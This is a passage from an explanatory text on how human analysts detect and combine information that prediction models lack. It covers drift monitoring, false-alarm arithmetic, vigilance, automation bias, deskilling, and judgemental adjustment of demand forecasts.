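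*Time to Retrain?* (2024) uses "data drift" for a change in the inputs, *P*(*X*), and "concept drift" for a change in how the outcome depends on them, *P*(*y* | *X*), while the inputs stay the same. It notes that many methods presented as detectors of concept drift monitor only *P*(*X*), on the assumption that the two kinds of drift occur together. Sometimes they do occur together. If the noise also drives families with large houses to sell, the mix of houses on the market shifts, and these methods may detect the change.

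Solozobov demonstrated the blind spot on records of 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club, covering 11 years. He altered the applicants' characteristics, the repayment outcomes, or both. Four monitors tracked the inputs, the distribution of the model's scores and two measures of how confident the model was. When only the outcomes changed, none of the four readings changed in any period. The same would happen with data other than loans, because a monitor that receives no outcomes must give the same reading whatever the outcomes are.

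More elaborate monitoring of the same data has the same limit. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) tracks how much each input contributes to the predictions, and it acknowledges that this cannot detect a changed relation between inputs and outcome. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) covers only drift that shows in the inputs. Checking whether several models disagree will not help if they all lack the same input.

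Input alarms also go off when nothing important has happened. Solozobov cites a 2022 study of supply-chain models in use, in which every test for a changed distribution was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. An analyst who investigates every alarm has less time for the news and the phone calls, which in slow businesses are the earliest source of information about a missing influence.

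### How many suspicions are right?

Suppose something outside the model's scope affects 10 of 1,000 predictions. A competent analyst reviews them all, flags 80% of the affected ones and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. That gives 8 correct flags and about 50 false ones, so only about 14% of the flags are correct.

If *b* is the share of predictions affected, *h* the share of those that the analyst catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

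*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is 1%, false alarms outnumber catches because there are 99 cases that could produce a false alarm for every case that could produce a catch. The table shows the effect of different improvements.

| What changes | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 | 49.5 | 14% |
| The analyst catches all ten | 10.0 | 49.5 | 17% |
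| The analyst is stricter but no more perceptive (catches 56%, 1% false alarms) | 5.6 | 9.9 | 36% |
| The analyst has clearer evidence (catches 80%, 1% false alarms) | 8.0 | 9.9 | 45% |
| The analyst reviews only 100 likely cases, 8 of them affected | 6.4 | 4.6 | 58% |
| A second person independently checks every flag, with the original rates | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |

Cutting false alarms helps a great deal, while catching more of the affected cases hardly helps. Reviewing a group where affected cases are more common, such as the shops near the road closure, also helps a great deal. The second check looks best, but that depends on the two people making unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if they read the same newspaper.

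Signal detection theory explains how the third and fourth rows differ. Engineers and psychologists developed it to describe how an observer picks out a faint signal from noise. It separates sensitivity, which is how well the observer can tell affected from unaffected cases, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer wants before flagging a case. A manager's complaints about false alarms can quickly raise the criterion. In the example, this makes the flags more reliable, but the analyst misses more than four of the ten affected predictions instead of two. To get fewer false alarms without more misses, the analyst needs better information, perhaps from a site visit or from facts that are easier to judge. Meehl's plaster cast provided this kind of information, because hardly anyone mistakes a healthy leg for a broken one.

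Whether 14% is acceptable depends on what the analyst does after a flag. If the analyst makes a two-minute phone call each time, 58 calls are worth making to find eight bad predictions. If the analyst changes each flagged prediction on suspicion alone, about 50 sound predictions are made worse to try to fix eight bad ones.

### Why watching is hard

Real observers become less alert as they work, unlike the analyst in this example, who is as alert at the thousandth case as at the first. In experiments the psychologist N. H. Mackworth published in 1948, people watching for rare, brief signals detected a clearly smaller share of them after half an hour. Bainbridge concluded from this research that nobody, however motivated, can keep a close watch for much more than half an hour on a display where little happens. She added that requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because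 people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The decline in vigilance is among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, according to Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*, but researchers still dispute its cause. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review some 75 years of research on it in *The vigilance decrement*. Since the early 1960s, researchers have used signal detection theory to try to explain it. Observers may become less sensitive, may want stronger evidence before they report anything, or may simply stop looking for a while. Early researchers suspected that wanting stronger evidence mattered most when events come slowly, as they do for most analysts. Rarity has a separate effect. In a 1960s experiment, participants looked at a row of six disks every two seconds and reported whether one was slightly larger. The rarer the larger disk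 was, the less often they reported one, whether or not it was there.

An analyst who has not met a real exception for weeks may therefore miss the next one unless it is blatant. This extrapolates from people who stared at disks to planners who read forecasts, take calls and get up for coffee. Such breaks probably help. Klein and Feltmate report that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

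Busy analysts can fail to check a model often enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of people who supervise automated systems and found that this failure, called complacency, occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention. A planner responsible for 2,000 products has competing tasks all day.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong, affects even people who look at that evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms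 correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. All of them could check the suggestion against the image in front of them. However, the AI was a simulation with an unusually high error rate, so the study cannot show how often radiologists give way to a real system.

Results with language models are similar. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described a randomised trial in *Trust or Verify?* with physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 of them, who diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on average,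 compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The averages include the three cases with correct recommendations, so the gap on the other three was presumably larger.

In a follow-up trial of a warning, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of six cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Such a light can expose faulty reasoning about the facts in the case description. But like an input alarm, it cannot detect a fact the description omits, such as the patient's new medication, because the three other models lack it too.

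The strength of automation bias varies with the people and the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the military academy at West Point. Participants first identified something themselves and then received advice, some of it wrong, that contradicted their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of the relevant cases and the cadets in 3.9%, but the cadets were not correspondingly more willing to accept good advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work.

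In all these experiments, the machine gave a wrong answer that the person could reject. Psychologists call accepting such an answer an error of commission. An analyst watching for missing influences is more prone to errors of omission, which means failing to act because the system raised no alarm. Friday's forecast looks as reasonable as Thursday's, and nothing on the screen prompts the analyst to think about roadworks.

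Bainbridge saw a further difficulty in asking people to check a machine that was installed because it did the job better than they could. She asked on what basis people whose judgement is too weak to make the decision should decide that the machine is wrong, and called this "an impossible task". Outside information partly solves this problem, because the planner can know that the road will be closed without being better than the model at forecasting. The objection still applies when the planner merely feels that the model's forecast is too high.

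### Losing the skill

Noticing that something is missing also takes knowledge of what usually matters, and people acquire that by making predictions themselves. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also had to keep track of what the process was currently doing. It took time to work this out, so some came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift. She proposed that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted the training to teach general strategies. Operators might need the most training for the most reliable systems, where they rarely have to step in.

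Evidence on whether AI erodes skill in this way is mixed. The best of it comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who had begun to use such software. In examinations done without it, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the software arrived to 22.4% afterwards, though other changes between the two periods may have contributed.

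Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for the same effect in Norway and did not find it. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the last phase was no different from the first. The trial does not rule out a real loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Neither study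 lasted long enough to include doctors who had trained with the software from the start, the group Bainbridge was worried about.

### A hotline with wrong scores

In experiments on automation bias, researchers plant errors and watch people miss them. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers observe trained staff working on real cases. In August 2016, the county's child maltreatment hotline introduced a model that gives each call a risk score from 1 to 20. When the score for the risk that a child will be placed outside the home reaches 18, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and call screeners need a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. For more than a year, the software calculated some inputs wrongly, often returning zero when a family had a history. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

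De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had done. Screeners sent for investigation 66% of the cases with a mandatory label, and 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault. The difference is modest, and more than half of the wrongly labelled cases were still investigated, although some may have deserved it for other reasons.

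The screeners were much better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, and around 30% of the rest. Where the label should have appeared, they were about as likely to order an investigation when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was right. The results of the investigations supported their judgment. Among the investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services in more than half of those with underestimated scores and in 15% of the others.

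Screeners could have produced the same pattern without ever recognising a wrong score, by ignoring the scores and judging each case from the call and the files. They did pay the model some attention, since the share of truly high-risk cases they sent for investigation rose from 58% before its introduction to 71% afterwards. But they seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering that the software was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have discovered the fault if the screen had displayed the inputs, though they might also have trusted those inputs and stopped opening the files.

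It probably helped that the screeners heard the call itself and could look up the correct family history in the county's administrative records. It probably also helped that they had learned the job before the model existed. It is not known whether people hired later would do as well, and it would be unethical to test this by showing false scores to a random half of them.

### Prompts and bounties

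Organisations can also try to make people look for influences the model lacks. Holstein and colleagues tested the mildest way, a reminder, with 664 people who predicted the prices of houses in Ames. Each participant saw eight facts about a house and a model's estimate based on only five of them. They practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each, and then predicted 12 more without feedback. One group received no reminder. Another read once, at the start, which three facts the model lacked. The third also saw those facts highlighted for every house.

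With the constant reminder, experienced house-hunters were more likely to start from the model's estimate and correct it for the missing facts. In the other groups, they tended to set the model aside and rely on their own reading of the facts. But the constant reminder did not significantly improve accuracy. Across all groups, participants came an average of $17,841 closer to the true price than the model did, compared with $17,466 without reminders and $20,226 with constant ones. A single reminder at the start increased the errors of less experienced participants.

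Reminders added little because people had already picked up the two useful facts. About 80% of participants mentioned at least one of the facts missing from the model when they described how they had made their predictions. This is not surprising, since they saw eight facts on one screen and got feedback on every practice house. The experiment therefore tests whether people use a fact the model lacks when it is shown to them. A planner has to think of the roadworks first, so a reminder might help more in that case.

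Paying people to find a model's mistakes is a stronger measure. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) tried this in *Beat the Machine* with models that identify web pages containing hate speech or adult content so that advertisers can avoid them. They wanted to find "unknown unknowns", the cases in which a model is confident and wrong. Routine checks are inefficient at finding these. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the model classifies 95% of pages of either kind correctly, a reviewer has to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one hate speech page that the model missed. Those pages will also include about 1,000 harmless ones that the model wrongly labeled as hate speech.

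Attenberg and colleagues first paid online workers up to 50 cents for any page that the model misjudged. Workers sent in harmless pages that the model had labelled hateful, because these were easiest to find, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the model was wrong. The researchers then split the task in two, with one part accepting only offensive pages that the model had labelled harmless, and made the reward proportional to the model's confidence in its mistake. In the final version, the model had misjudged 27% of the pages submitted in the hate-speech task, compared with 9% of the pages that reviewers checked in a sample spread evenly across the model's confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The model had been completely confident in a quarter of the errors that the workers found.

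The comparison somewhat favors the workers, because they saw how the model classified a page before they submitted it and could discard their failures, whereas the reviewers had to count every page in their sample. But the kind of error the workers found is more important than the rate. A new model trained on the pages they found could tell the offensive ones from the harmless ones, which suggests that the original model had missed whole areas and not just a few odd pages. A model trained on the reviewers' sample did poorly on the pages the workers found.

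Later methods help people decide where to look. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) divide the cases into groups and use an algorithm to choose which group a person checks next, favouring groups where earlier checks found confident errors. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) summarise a model's confident predictions as simple rules and challenge workers to think of exceptions. Anyone who read the rule "film lovers go to the movies on Fridays" could easily have thought of an exception like Meehl's professor.

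These methods need someone who can quickly judge whether the model was wrong. Trusted reviewers could tell within hours whether a page contained hate speech, but no reviewer can tell today whether a borrower will default in two years. A lender offering such a bounty would have to wait for the loan to mature before paying it.

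## How should outside information be combined with the model's prediction?

An analyst who has found an influence outside the model's scope still has to express its effect as a number. Suppose a bakery's model predicts sales of 300 loaves on Friday, and the planner knows that the road outside will be closed. The planner could enter 290, 250 or 150, depending on how much the closure will reduce sales and how the planner uses the model's prediction.

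### Adding what the model left out

The ideal is to keep the model's prediction and add the effect of whatever it leaves out. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, which they first circulated in 2022, studied this with invented products whose demand follows a known rule:

demand = 131 + 1.6*A* + 0.75*B* + noise

A person knows two facts about a product, *A* and *B*, but the algorithm uses only *A*. When *A* is 50, the algorithm predicts 131 + 80 = 211. If *B* is 100, the best prediction is 211 + 75 = 286, and if *B* is 10, it is 211 + 7.5 = 218.5. Any remaining error is noise, which nobody can predict. The algorithm's prediction already accounts for *A*, so the person only has to work out what *B* adds.

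In this example the algorithm's figure contains nothing for *B*, which is rare in practice. If developers fit a model to past sales in which *B* averaged 40 and was unrelated to *A*, the average effect of *B* (0.75 × 40 = 30) ends up in the constant, which becomes 161. An analyst should then add 0.75 for each unit of *B* above 40 and subtract 0.75 for each unit below it. In general,

best prediction = model's prediction + effect × (actual value − value expected from the model's inputs).

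For example, a house-price model fitted in a town where half the kitchens are new already includes half the value of a new kitchen. If a new kitchen adds $20,000 to a house's price, the analyst should add $10,000 to the estimate for a house with a new kitchen and subtract $10,000 for a house without one. If larger houses are more likely to have new kitchens, the right correction also varies with floor area.

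Probabilities need a different sum, because adding percentage points could take the total past 100. The standard method is to convert the model's probability into odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The analyst then multiplies the odds by how much more common the new fact is in cases where the event happens:

new odds = model's odds × *P*(fact | event) / *P*(fact | no event)

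Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a 20% chance of default, or odds of 0.25. The loan officer learns that the applicant's employer is about to close, which is three times as common among people who default as among people who repay. Multiplying the odds by three gives 0.75, or a probability of 43%. For an applicant who started at 80%, the same news raises the odds from 4 to 12 and the probability to 92%. The probability rises by 23 points in the first case and 12 in the second, so a rule such as "add 20 points for a closing employer" would be wrong for most applicants.

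The factor of three must be estimated from applicants whom the model cannot tell apart. If the model uses the applicant's industry, and that industry is in decline, the 20% already includes part of the effect of the bad news.

When the model's prediction and outside information are combined using odds, two weak warnings can add up to a strong one. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues give an example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. One person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A model flags 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, and a doctor using unrelated evidence has the same rates. If only one assessment is available and it flags the patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient, it is 83.1%. Averaging the two separate estimates would still give 6.5%.

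### Splitting the difference

Most people do average, according to Balakrishnan and colleagues. Their term for the habit is naive advice weighting. A person forms an estimate, looks at the model's and settles somewhere between them:

final prediction = *w* × model's prediction + (1 − *w*) × own estimate

Here *w* is the weight on the model, from 0 (the person ignores it) to 1 (the person copies it). It is naive to keep *w* the same whether or not the person knows something useful that the model does not, though using a weighted average is not a mistake in itself.

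Suppose an analyst sees both *A* and *B* but always predicts 20 too low. The table shows what happens when *A* is 50.

| | *B* = 100 | *B* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best prediction | 286 | 218.5 |
| Model | 211 (75 too low) | 211 (7.5 too low) |
| Analyst's own estimate | 266 (20 too low) | 198.5 (20 too low) |
| Halfway between the two | 238.5 (47.5 too low) | 204.75 (13.75 too low) |
| Model plus 0.6 for each unit of *B* | 271 (15 too low) | 217 (1.5 too low) |

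When *B* is 100, averaging the two estimates loses more than half of what the analyst knew. When *B* is 10, the analyst has almost nothing to add, and the average is less accurate than the model's prediction. In both columns the best prediction lies outside the interval between the two estimates, so no weighted average of them can reach it. The analyst in the last row starts from 211 and adds only the effect of *B*. This analyst underestimates *B* by a fifth but still predicts more accurately than anyone else in the table.

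Choosing a better constant weight helps little. If *B* is 100 for one product in ten and 10 for the rest, the best constant weight on the model is about 0.26, which gives a mean squared error of 370. An analyst who used the model's figure when *B* is 10 and their own when *B* is 100 would have a mean squared error of 91. The analyst who adds 0.6 per unit of *B* would have a mean squared error of 25.

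In the first experiment, 359 online participants saw the algorithm's predictions while forecasting demand for 20 products. Much as the formula describes, they followed the algorithm too closely when *B* mattered and not closely enough when it did not, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI*, Balakrishnan's essay for fellow researchers and students, suggests that people carry over a habit from human advisers, whom they trust to about the same degree each time. That may be reasonable with a colleague, whose oversights are hard to identify, but a model's blind spots are fixed and people can list them.

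The second experiment tested this. Among 521 participants, those told that the algorithm used only *A*, but not how it used *A*, made errors 25% smaller. A third experiment also steered participants away from averaging and asked them to depart from the algorithm only because of information they alone had. Error fell by 34%. Balakrishnan puts the reduction relative to disclosure alone at 21%, so disclosure alone presumably reduced error by about 16% in this experiment.

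The results of the demand experiments look better than those of the most similar study, on house prices in Ames, where constantly reminding people of the facts missing from the model did not significantly improve accuracy. Differences between the tasks may explain this. The demand experiments had only two inputs, so people who were told "the algorithm uses only *A*" knew all they needed to know. In Ames there were eight facts, and most participants had already spotted what the model lacked. A commercial model may have hundreds of inputs, and a list that long is much harder to use. The 25% is therefore probably close to the most that disclosure can achieve. Disclosure takes almost no effort, though, and an analyst who doesn't know the model's inputs cannot attempt the ideal sum.

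### Counting the same evidence twice

In the disease example, the probability rises from 6.5% to 83.1% only if the doctor and the model have unrelated evidence. If both flags come from the same blood test, the doctor's flag adds nothing to the model's, and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the agreement for independent confirmation will arrive at 83.1% and may treat a patient who is very probably healthy.

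Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found it among radiologists in 2023, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists did not account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's predictions, and they gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own.

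People show the second tendency toward other people as well as machines. In an experiment reported in *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon and colleagues, 2026), 4,489 people in Britain and the United States received some information themselves and some from a partner. They responded 17% less to the partner's information, even though it reached them perfectly. Showing both kinds with identical animations did not help, and neither did doubling the stakes. The two mistakes may partly cancel out, because someone who underrates a model that has mostly the same evidence as they do counts that evidence less than twice. But this is unreliable, because the same person will also underrate a model that has new evidence.

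Amin and colleagues work out how much harm double counting does by imagining a large pool of small, equally informative clues about an outcome. The person has some of the clues and the model uses some, and the overlap, *λ*, is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each source is but treats the two as unrelated.

The amount of information is measured by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let *m* be the precision of the model's information and *T* the sum of three precisions: the person's, the model's, and that of the general knowledge available before anyone looks at the case. The person's expected squared error is then

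1/*T* + 2*λm*/*T*².

The first term is what the error would be if the two sources were unrelated. The second is the error added by the overlap, which reduces the amount of new information and leads to double counting. The table applies the formula to a person whose own information and general knowledge each have a precision of 1, with an overlap of 60%.

| Precision of the model's information | Error of the person alone | Error of the model alone | Error of a person who counts shared clues twice | Error of a person who combines correctly |
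|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weak model makes this person's predictions slightly worse, even though it contains some new information. With the middling model, the person predicts better than either does alone. The strong model predicts better by itself than with the person's help, although someone who combined the sources correctly could still improve on it a little.

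Amin and colleagues prove that when the overlap is below 50%, even a weak model helps a person who double counts. Above 50%, the model helps only if it reaches a minimum precision, which is 0.4 in this example. In the same example, when the overlap exceeds 75%, the person and model together can't outperform both the person alone and the model alone, however strong the model is. Improving the model doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. If a doctor already knows 60% of what is in the patient records, and developers build a model that extracts more from the same records, the doctor will still already know about 60% of what it extracts.

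The exact thresholds depend on the errors being bell-shaped and the clues being similar in size, and the researchers leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to later work. Even without exact thresholds, an analyst should ask whether the model reached its conclusion in the same way they did before treating its agreement as support.

Byun and Wilder describe a way to do this. The analyst first works out what the model would be expected to predict, given the analyst's own estimate, and reacts only to the difference:

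prediction = own estimate + *b* × (model's prediction − expected model prediction)

Suppose a planner expects to sell 200 units and knows from experience that the model tends to predict about 210 when she expects 200. If it predicts 210, she has learned nothing and should stay at 200. If it predicts 230, the surprise is 20 units, and giving it a weight *b* of 0.3 raises her forecast by 6, to 206. An analyst who doesn't know how accurate the model is should choose a small *b*.

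Even this careful rule may not help if the person and the model tend to make similar errors. Byun and Wilder show that the more similar their errors are, the better the model has to be, or the worse the person, before using the model is certain to reduce error. They measured this similarity for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two language models from 2025. The correlation between human and model errors was .96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, and .22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments.

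Adding the model's forecasts to the human ones brought correspondingly small gains. The mean squared error on ForecastBench was 0.154 with or without them, and in the survey experiments it fell from 0.0052 to 0.0051. Prompts that asked the model to argue against the obvious answer made its errors less like people's, but the correlation between the two became negative only in the survey experiments, where the error fell to 0.0049. Rescaling the human forecasts before adding anything to them helped far more, reducing the error on ForecastBench from 0.514 to 0.154. This assumes the best possible rescaling, so a correction learned from past forecasts would reduce the error somewhat less.

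### Leaving the sum to a formula

If people weigh evidence badly, an organisation can collect their judgement separately and use a formula to combine it with the model's prediction. The oldest formula is a plain average. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch argued for it in 1990 under the slogan "50% model + 50% manager", after finding in five business forecasting tasks that manager and model together predicted better than either alone.

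Averaging the person's and the model's predictions works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If each has a mean squared error of 100 and their errors are unrelated, the average has an error of 50. If the errors have a correlation of .8, it is 90. With unrelated errors, the average beats the model alone as long as the person's mean squared error is less than three times the model's. With a correlation of .8, that limit drops to about 1.2 times.

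A fixed average automates naive advice weighting and has the same weakness, because it gives the manager's judgement half the weight whether the manager knows nothing special or knows about the road closure. It is more consistent than the human version, since the weight doesn't change with the manager's mood. It suits organisations that cannot tell which cases involve outside information. Armstrong and Collopy, in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, reviewed 47 studies of averaging and four other procedures, nearly all published after 1984. They concluded that adding judgement generally improves accuracy when the experts know the field and when there are significant trends.

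Another approach is to ask people only how much the algorithm's forecast should change because of what they alone know. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compared this with asking them for a complete forecast. Both methods would convey the same information if people were perfectly consistent. But people are erratic, and a complete forecast is affected by their erratic handling of the information the algorithm already has, as well as of what they alone know.

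Suppose, for example, that the effect of *B* varies across products with a standard deviation of 20, so a model that ignores it has a squared error of 400, not counting noise. The analyst's mistakes in handling *A* have a standard deviation of 20, and those in handling *B* have one of 10. If the analyst gives a complete forecast, the formula can subtract the model's prediction and treat the remainder as an estimate of *B*'s effect. But the remainder contains both kinds of mistake, with a total variance of 400 + 100 = 500. The best the formula can do is add 44% of the remainder to the model's prediction, which reduces the squared error to 222. If the analyst gives only the adjustment for *B*, the mistakes have a variance of 100, so the formula can add 80% of the adjustment and reduce the squared error to 80.

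Ibrahim and colleagues proved that the advantage grows with people's random error in using the public facts and shrinks with their random error in using the private ones. In the example, if the slips in handling *B* had a standard deviation of 30, the errors would be 306 and 277, and the choice of question would hardly matter. Their experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. The method requires analysts to know what the model uses. An analyst who wrongly thinks it ignores school holidays will include them in the adjustment, and the formula will count them twice.

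A formula can also correct a person's habitual errors. *Human judgment*, a chapter in an online forecasting textbook, describes a method named after the economist Henri Theil. The organisation takes a planner's past forecasts and fits a straight line that predicts actual demand from them. If the line is

demand = 20 + 0.8 × forecast,

this planner exaggerates. The formula turns a forecast of 200 into 180 and one of 60 into 68. The chapter reports some evidence that the correction works well but warns that people's biases change as they gain experience. A planner who knows about the correction may also try to outwit it, perhaps by entering 225 to get 200. The procedure of Alur and colleagues, which fits a separate line within each group of cases that the models cannot tell apart, is a more selective relative of this method.

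Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, went further and did not ask the planner for a number at all. In their method, Human-Guided Learning, the planner only reports that a special event, such as a promotion, is coming, and an algorithm estimates its effect from earlier occasions. In a simplified version, a bakery's planner has marked five past Saturdays as "street festival", and sales on those days exceeded the model's forecast by 40, 55, 35, 60 and 50 loaves. The next time the planner marks a street festival, the algorithm adds the average, 48 loaves, to the model's forecast.

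This division suits what each side does well, because the planner knows a festival is coming and the formula can estimate its effect from bread sales at earlier festivals. The planner's optimism can affect the forecast only if they tick the box too often. However, a tick changes the forecast by the same amount for a small fair as for a national cup final. A related method, Integrative Judgment Learning, lets the planner state how strong the effect will be and leaves the rest to the algorithm. If the planner's estimates average 80 loaves and the real effect averages 48, a formula can learn to use 60% of whatever the planner enters, so the forecast still rises more for the final than for the fair.

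Brau and colleagues tested these methods in a laboratory experiment and on a partner company's records, which covered more than three million events, according to Walton College's *Using Automation as a Tool in Forecasting*. Human-Guided Learning was more accurate than four established methods: letting planners adjust the forecast directly, correcting their forecasts statistically, averaging, and using their forecasts as one of the model's inputs. It did about as well as Integrative Judgment Learning, and in some circumstances better. Planners helped most when their input was most limited, though a company with fewer past events would give the algorithm much less to learn from. Aloysius has since proposed, in Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, that the forecasting process should automatically measure and correct the biases of both planners and AI systems.

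Using people's forecasts as a model input did worse in that comparison, but it has worked elsewhere. *Predictably Unpredictable?* examined new seasonal products at the manufacturer Canyon Bicycles. A machine-learning model with only statistical inputs had 24% less error than the experts. Adding the experts' forecasts as an input reduced the model's error by a further 14%. New bicycles have no sales history of their own, so the experts probably had more to contribute than they would for a product that sells steadily every week. Companies have much larger records on whether planners' own adjustments help in everyday business.

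Most of these formulas need data from past cases. Theil's correction needs only the planner's forecasts and the outcomes, but working out how much weight to give a person's judgement alongside the model's prediction requires joint records of the judgement, the prediction and the outcome. Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg showing that, without such records, no way of combining two well-calibrated predictions can be sure to improve on both, except under restrictive conditions. A broken-leg case is the hardest for a formula because it may be the first of its kind. If the road outside the bakery has never closed before, there are no earlier closures to average, and the planner has to supply the number.

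## Do planners' adjustments improve business forecasts?

A company that makes or sells thousands of products needs a forecast for each one every week or month to decide how much to produce or order. Software makes the first forecasts. A demand planner then reviews them, often in a meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production, and changes some. Many companies keep the software's forecast, the planner's forecast and the eventual sales, so researchers can check a very large number of adjustments against what happened.

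The software often uses exponential smoothing, which moves the last forecast part of the way towards the latest sales:

new forecast = old forecast + *α* × (latest sales − old forecast)

With *α* = 0.2, if the forecast was 500 tins of soup and sales were 550, the next forecast is 510. The formula uses only the product's own sales history, so the planner has to add or subtract the effect of a half-price promotion next month, a price rise or the loss of a supermarket chain that used to buy 100 tins. The planner also has to correct the forecast after a promotion. If the promotion lifts sales from 500 to 900, the formula raises the next forecast to 580, although the promotion is over.

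### Four companies in Britain

The best-known study of this routine covers a pharmaceutical company, a food manufacturer, a maker of own-label cleaning products and a national retailer. Fildes, Goodwin and their colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts, interviewed the forecasters and sat in on review meetings (*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin, 2007). The pharmaceutical company alone held 17 such meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

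On average, planners adjusted 75% of the software's forecasts. The retailer's four forecasters changed only about 8% of their more than 26,000 weekly forecasts, so the 75% figure must describe the three manufacturers. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the working paper behind the study, reports a share of 19% for all four companies together, because most of the forecasts came from the retailer.

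Forecast value added is the change in accuracy that one step of the forecasting process produces. At the companies other than the retailer, the planners' adjustments reduced the mean absolute percentage error (the gap between forecast and sales, divided by sales and averaged across forecasts) by 3.6 percentage points. The working paper's figures for the manufacturers show that this modest gain is the average of a large gain and a large loss.

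| | Forecasts adjusted upwards | Forecasts adjusted downwards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 4,013 | 3,392 |
| Mean error before adjustment | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Mean error after adjustment | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Median error before adjustment | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Median error after adjustment | 17.6% | 15.7% |
| Right direction, but too small | 34% | 47% |
| Right direction, but too large | 32% | 25% |
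| Wrong direction | 34% | 28% |

Downward adjustments reduced the mean error by about 20 points, while upward ones raised it by more than 10. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the companies had banned upward adjustments, the gain would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6, but the higher figure is an average over only the remaining downward adjustments. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners had adjusted, the gain would have been about 9 points.

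The planners' adjustments look better when judged by median error, which fell after both upward and downward adjustments. The typical upward adjustment helped somewhat, but a minority of very bad ones raised the mean error. Measuring errors as percentages also exaggerates the difference between upward and downward adjustments. If a shop sells 100 units, a forecast of zero has an error of 100%, but a forecast of 400 has an error of 300%. An upward adjustment that goes badly wrong can therefore add far more to the mean than a downward one.

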